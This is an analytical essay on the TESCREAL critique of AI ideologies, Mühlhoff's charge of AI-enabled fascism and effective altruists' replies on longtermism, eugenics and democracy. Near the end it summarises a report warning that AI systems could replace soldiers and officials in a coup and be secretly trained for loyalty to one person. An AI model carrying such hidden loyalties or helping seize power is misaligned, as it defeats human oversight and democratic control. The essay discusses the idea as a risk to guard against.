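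| Main evidence | Writings of leading figures, shared membership, funding of AGI companies | Ties between investors, neoreactionaries and the Trump government; AI in public administration |
| Main harm | Untestable systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power | Automated unequal treatment and the erosion of democracy and the rule of law |
| Remedy | Systems with defined tasks | Regulation, democratic control of the industry and a coalition to defend the rule of law |

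Mühlhoff's account of harm differs from Gebru and Torres's in emphasis, since they also object to the concentration of power. Fascism appears in their history too, which covers the Nazi sterilisation programme. But they use the Nazi case to show where eugenics led and don't use fascism to explain the AGI race, whereas Mühlhoff calls the whole danger fascism.

The remedies differ more, because an engineer could start on a system with a defined task immediately, whereas Mühlhoff's coalition requires a change in party politics. His idea, taken mainly from the British journalist Paul Mason, is that the left and conservatives should identify anti-democratic forces, isolate them and defend the rule of law together. He also wants democrats to help shape AI instead of leaving the subject to the right. Mokre cannot tell whether the coalition would exclude only fascists or also anti-democrats on the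 left. Walli thinks Mühlhoff neglects theory when he presents stricter regulation of technology as practical anti-fascism. The coalition also has a tactical problem, because a conservative who would gladly vote to regulate welfare algorithms might refuse to do so under an anti-fascist label.

### Whether the word fits

Walli's main criticism is that Mühlhoff ignores decades of research on fascism and relies on essayistic books by Umberto Eco, Michela Murgia and Mason. He lists several omissions, including Arendt's work on totalitarian power, Emilio Gentile's on politics as a sacred cause, and Roger Griffin's on national rebirth. A short book can leave out a lot, so these omissions matter only if the missing research would have changed Mühlhoff's diagnosis.

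In hpd's *Faschismusexperte*, an interview from September 2026, Griffin says that fascists believe a once-great nation is threatened by decadence and can become great again, but not through democracy. He classes Trump as a radical right-wing populist rather than a fascist, because Trump uses the power he won in elections to make democracy less liberal but does not try to replace the system. By the same test, Yarvin is hardly a fascist, since his collection of corporate mini-states would leave no nation to be reborn. Griffin also insists on separating the aim of fascism from its methods. He points out that Mussolini's Italy had no state-directed antisemitism for many years and still counts as fascist. Two of Mühlhoff's three marks of fascism, violence and technology, are methods.

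Mokre objects that the definition is too broad to separate fascist from non-fascist movements on the right, or even right from left. Iran in 2022 and 2023 is a useful test, since Griffin treats it as a clear case of political religion, which he distinguishes from fascism.

Iran meets the first mark. A council half-appointed by the supreme leader decided who could stand for election, and the law gave women fewer rights than men. It also meets the third, because in 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves. The second mark is harder to apply. Security forces killed hundreds of people during the protests of 2022, but they were acting for the state, and Mühlhoff means violence outside the state's monopoly. If state violence counts, Iran is fascist by his definition, and so are many other dictatorships. If it doesn't, a fascist movement stops meeting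 the definition once it controls the police, as Mokre notices. Both readings are a problem for the definition, so Mokre's objection succeeds.

Mühlhoff anticipates the complaint in the book. According to Kremers, he answers that too much is at stake, and that anyone who defines fascism too narrowly may recognise its early forms too late. This is a reasonable defence of using a broad definition as a warning sign. But doctors follow a screening test that raises many false alarms with a more exact test, and Mühlhoff doesn't offer one. Kremers rightly adds that the word "fascism" sounds urgent because of Hitler and Mussolini, and that a much wider concept doesn't automatically warrant the same urgency. Nosthoff and Maschewski (2025), in *Politik der dunklen Aufklärung*, write of a "right-authoritarian turn" in Silicon Valley, and Mühlhoff could adopt that term and keep almost everything he says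 about the benefits office. Coeckelbergh (2026) does use the word "fascism", however, and in *Technofascism* finds "striking resemblances" between historical fascism and mechanisms of control that have come with new technology.

Mokre's complaint that economic interests are missing is a fair criticism of Mühlhoff's definition but less fair to his work as a whole, since *The Ethics of AI* is largely about profit. The omission matters because an economic account might explain the alliance more simply. A company that wants government contracts and light regulation has reason to court whoever is in power, whether or not it has a theory of posthumanity. The media theorist Christian Fuchs gives an economic account, summarised in Paderborn University's *New article by Christian Fuchs in the journal Philosophy and Social Criticism*, in which digital fascism is rooted in capitalism and reorganised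 through digital infrastructure. Griffin would disagree with Fuchs and Mokre, because he gives capitalism only a minor place in his definition.

AI's central role is also uncertain. Mokre mentions the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which he thinks could not have happened without false news on social media but did not require AI. The claim that AI makes it cheaper to watch and sort a population would be easier to defend.

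Mokre's most damaging remark is that TESCREAL adherents play only marginal roles in both the tech industry and the Trump government. A few adherents could still matter, since one investor with Thiel's money can have more influence than a thousand engineers, but then Mühlhoff needs to show what those few did because of these ideas. Mokre observes that the book also connects the industry to the government through the merger of money and personnel that Musk represents. The danger of that merger doesn't depend on Musk knowing about longtermism.

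## How effective altruists have answered

Effective altruists have replied to Torres, and sometimes to Torres and Gebru together, but none seems to have replied to Mühlhoff, in German or English. Mühlhoff keeps a long public list of reviews, interviews and events, and identifies none of them as a reply from effective altruists. Reactions to the English edition may still come.

Two of the fullest replies are older than the acronym. In 2021 Torres published a short book and two magazine essays against longtermism. Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the book in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's Oxford institute, answered the essays, and Torres responded in *A Harmful Idea*, going through the first half of her text almost line by line. The main reply to the bundle thesis is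 Ozy Brennan's June 2024 essay in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan mostly addresses Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru.

The tone was often bitter, and few of the arguments went beyond a second round. Moderators of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, banned Torres for a year after an angry exchange below Belfield's post. Torres thinks honest debate is nearly impossible because people who depend on the movement's money are afraid to criticise it.

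### The bundle

Brennan accepts much of the thesis. Like Torres, Brennan thinks the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Andreessen makes sense only in light of assumptions the two men share, such as that human minds are nothing special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would be struck by how much the two parties agree on, such as holding elections and the right to criticise rulers, and an outsider to Silicon Valley may likewise need to have the two men's shared assumptions explained.

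Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting anybody to become posthuman. Many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Torres has denied ever claiming that all effective altruists are TESCREALists. In a list of questions and answers that appeared at about the same time as Brennan's essay, Torres excluded those who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. This concession is sensible, but it limits the thesis to part of the movement. In *EA survey 2024 cause prioritization*, respondents on average gave the highest priority to AI risks and to global health and poverty, the second of which has nothing to do with AGI. Averages can't show whether the movement has two camps or many members who care about both causes.

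*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by a supporter of effective altruism, rejects the grouping altogether. To show that a loose enough category can discredit anything, it imagines a critic who groups democracy with fascism and communism as "Demotism", or rule in the name of the people, and then blames democracy for the millions the other two killed. Neoreactionaries do use the word this way.

The parody is a good reply to anyone who infers that effective altruism is bad because cosmism is. It is a weaker objection to grouping the movements together, because several of them shared founders and offices, unlike democrats and fascists. A historian tracing where the AGI companies got their founders and early money has good reason to study those movements together.

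Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, strengthens the historical case in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), although she does not use the acronym TESCREAL or mention Brennan. She argues that the concern with the far future came first. In the usual account, effective altruism began with Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty, took shape under the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and only later turned to the far future. But Bostrom coined "existential risk" in 2002 for threats to humanity's development into posthumans, and in 2003 he argued that reducing such risks should come before everything else. Ord was working with him by 2006. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a blog post in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement its name, and Ord was active on one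 of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009.

Crary concludes that longtermism came before effective altruism. She is right about the ideas, though not about the word. Her evidence that effective altruism grew out of discussions about AI is weaker. The phrase in Yudkowsky's post may be a coincidence, and Crary infers that Ord "would have been aware of" the rationalist route to effective altruism without showing that he took it. Still, her dates count against the view that Torres and Gebru grouped unrelated movements. They do not answer Brennan's objection, because the friendships of a few founders in 2006 do not show what a donor believes today.

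### Longtermist ethics

Belfield concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". He finds some of Bostrom's ethical views unusual and thinks Bostrom's early papers put the argument in needlessly strange ways. But he denies that the criticisms apply to Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) or to other recent longtermist work.

One such criticism concerns minuscule probabilities. Bostrom multiplied tiny reductions in risk by gigantic future populations, and Belfield says longtermists don't need either. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years. With eight billion people every century, that still makes 80 trillion people. Ord also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies, such as robust arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10%. Take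 the lowest figure, and assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive. The expected gain is then

1/6 × 1/100 × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 13 million lives,

all of them lives of people who already exist. Nobody has to count a single future person to find that worthwhile.

The calculation is only as reliable as Ord's estimate of one in six, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within decades will worry about AI, and others will worry more about the climate. But in the reply to Balwit, Torres put the chance of human extinction this century at "perhaps between 15 and 25 percent", which is about as high as Ord's figure. Torres and Ord certainly disagreed about why extinction would be bad, and may also have disagreed about how much of the danger comes from AI.

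Torres illustrates this with two invented characters. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that time. Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so the two acts are equally bad if they cause the same loss of wellbeing. Torres rejects this, because people who never exist can't suffer or miss anything. Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone alive has become sterile. She thinks that, beyond the grief of would-be parents, it would be a loss if nobody were left to laugh at a joke or listen to music, but Torres disagrees.

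Belfield and Balwit deny that longtermism requires utilitarianism. Belfield points to Ord's use of other traditions, including virtue ethics and the idea that we owe it to past generations to carry on what they began. Torres answers that the best-known defences of longtermism depend mostly on total utilitarianism. Contractualism, by contrast, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person who will never exist cannot complain, so Torres thinks contractualists have no reason to become longtermists.

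Both sides have a point, because they are defending and attacking different versions of the case for preventing extinction. A duty to one's ancestors is a good reason to prevent it, but not a reason to rank a tiny reduction in risk above saving millions of people today, the ranking that alarms Torres. Belfield also argues that a person's date of birth matters no more than their race, and that the living exploit future generations, who have no vote. This is persuasive about Joey's victims, who will exist and die, but it doesn't help with Suzy's case, where there is no one to exploit.

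### The Long Reflection

Torres also objects that longtermists have already decided what the future should look like. Torres finds it outrageous that Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers both a nuclear war that starved nine billion people and 800 million years of good lives at roughly today's level of technology.

Belfield answers with Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. Belfield also cites the "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe, works out what it wants before it does anything irreversible. Its proponents would postpone transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it was over. If people then chose to stay human and remain on Earth, Belfield says, longtermists would not necessarily see this as a catastrophe.

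The word "necessarily" matters because Ord writes in *The Precipice* that preserving humanity for ever as it is now could also squander its potential. The two statements are compatible if each generation chooses a modest life and leaves the next one free to choose differently. They conflict if a generation makes that choice permanent, which a society might have to do if it wanted to rule out dangerous technologies.

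Torres calls the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas in the literature but doesn't explain why in the reply to Balwit. An obvious practical problem is that a single company or state could spoil the reflection for everyone by going ahead with enhancement, so somebody would need the power to stop it. Belfield does not say who would have this power or how the rest of humanity would hold them to account.

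### Extreme conclusions

Torres fears that someone who took longtermism seriously could justify almost anything, and cites an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström in which a government destroys Germany with nuclear weapons to remove a small risk of extinction. Belfield replies that philosophers have raised this kind of objection against every form of consequentialism, and that it's an odd one to bring against people who work for disarmament. He also rejects the global surveillance system that Bostrom has explored as a defence against individuals with devastating weapons. He thinks the main threats come from states and large companies, so watching everyone would achieve little.

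Brennan is more candid about the theory. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan defends this by arguing that human reason is fallible, so a person who believes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. But Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled way to decide where to stop, and that people become uncomfortable when asked how they chose their own stopping point. So the restraint depends on the people and their habits, and a critic may reasonably ask what happens when someone with less restraint and more power adopts the theory.

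Brennan also attacks Torres's alternative to longtermism, a 2021 proposal that humanity slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan points out that for most of history about half of all children died before fifteen, while 96% now survive, and that premature babies and many disabled people depend on technology to stay alive. This is a strong reply to that proposal, but not a defense of the AGI companies, because people can build incubators and vaccines without AGI, and Gebru and Torres's later call for systems with defined tasks would allow both.

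### Eugenics and race

Effective altruists have answered much less fully on eugenics. Brennan cut the discussion of it from the *Asterisk* essay and posted it on a blog. *Against TESCREALISM* denies outright that effective altruism descends from eugenics. It traces the movement to MacAskill, Ord and Singer and states that none of them is a eugenicist. The post also accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin, as if having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather made a person a eugenicist.

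Balwit concedes that transhumanism has been linked with dark practices, but says the same of modern medicine, whose researchers once experimented on prisoners of war. Her comparison is partly fair, but doctors responded to those abuses with rules on consent, which raises the question of what transhumanists have put in place. Transhumanists could probably best answer that parents who choose freely among embryos are doing something very different from a state that sterilises people by force. Gebru and Torres would still call the result eugenics and ask how free such choices are once employers and schools reward enhanced children.

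The genetic fallacy objection also addresses only half of the charge, the half about the movement's origins. Gebru and Torres say that people in the movement still rank human beings by intelligence, and they cite Bostrom's email and the scoring system that Carla Cremer reported. Neither Brennan's essay nor *Against TESCREALISM* answers this claim about present attitudes for those two cases.

Effective altruists have replied more fully to the charge of white supremacy. The charge rests mainly on a passage in a doctoral thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might do more for the long-term future than saving one in a poor country. Balwit answers that other things are not equal, since money goes much further in poor countries. She adds that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living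 on a student income of about $20,000. Torres praises the donations but says they are beside the point, because a theory that reaches such a conclusion even in principle is mistaken.

Torres is right that good conduct doesn't justify a bad argument. But Beckstead is reasoning about the side effects of saving someone, and he holds that all lives have equal value in themselves. A hospital uses the same reasoning when it vaccinates its nurses first. The passage is a good example of how longtermist arguments can favour people who are already well off, but "white supremacy" is a poor description of it.

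Another defender's forum post, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, turns a related charge back on Torres and Gebru by tracing their complaints about millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise, to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if the history is right, it doesn't help effective altruists much, because they can't reject Torres's ideas for their origins if they hold that origins don't discredit their own.

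### Which replies reach Mühlhoff

Brennan's objection to the TESCREAL bundle applies to Mühlhoff at least as strongly as to Torres. According to Mokre's summary, Mühlhoff attributes anti-democratic convictions to transhumanism and longtermism as such. Brennan's effective altruist who fears AI and doesn't want to become posthuman is a counterexample, as is any longtermist who wants stronger democratic control of technology.

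Belfield's defence of Ord only partly answers Mühlhoff, who argues that under longtermism vast future populations make the interests of the living negligible. This is true of strong longtermism but not of the modest form. Brennan's attack on halting innovation does not apply to Mühlhoff, who wants to regulate technology rather than stop it. The genetic fallacy is a problem for his remarks about eugenics, but his main concern is the ideologies' current political effects.

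*Against TESCREALISM* answers the political charge with survey data, and the 2024 EA Survey has newer figures. About 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. Of the 520 left or centre-left respondents whom the organisers could track from the 2022 survey, three had moved to the centre-right and none to the right. These numbers make it hard to describe the membership as a recruiting ground for Trump. But the organisers cannot tell how well their 2,078 respondents represent the movement, they lost track of about three quarters of the earlier respondents, and the survey dates from before Trump's second term.

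People on the left can also distrust voters. Torres calls leading longtermists "deeply anti-democratic" and quotes Ben Goertzel, who sees in Bostrom and Yudkowsky an elitist willingness to let a small group develop advanced AI in secret. A survey of whether people lean left or right would not measure that attitude.

Longtermists' own research is better evidence on this point. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* with Forethought, a research group to which MacAskill belongs. They argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but that AI systems could take over those jobs and obey. They think heads of AI companies, as well as heads of state, could seize power this way, and they warn that someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to one person. Mühlhoff could agree with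 much of this, and it directly contradicts the idea that longtermists as such are indifferent to democracy.

However, neither the survey nor the report can establish how an ideology serves people in power. Even if every longtermist were a sincere democrat, the head of an AI company could still use their argument to present the race to AGI as a benefit to trillions of future people and dismiss complaints about working conditions or energy use as short-sighted. Crary thinks this is already happening. She describes longtermism as a way for AI companies to launder their reputations, and notes that Elon Musk has called his businesses philanthropy and Bostrom's 2003 paper "likely the most important paper ever written".

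Musk's praise shows that he likes the idea, but not that it changed any of his decisions or persuaded anyone to leave his companies alone. Balwit also argues more generally that an autocrat can use almost any ideology as cover, so the possibility counts for little against this one. She is right that misuse alone proves nothing, but some ideologies make better cover than others. A doctrine in which future people vastly outnumber the living is more convenient for a company with many present-day critics than a doctrine of workers' rights would be.

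Crary also observes that Trump's second term has brought a shift from "doomers", who fear that AGI could destroy humanity, to accelerationists, who are wholly positive about AI. This counts against Mühlhoff. Ord's one-in-six estimate is of little use to accelerationists because it is an argument for caution. If an ideology now helps the tech industry in Washington, it is more likely to be accelerationism than longtermism, and accelerationism isn't one of the seven ideologies in the acronym.
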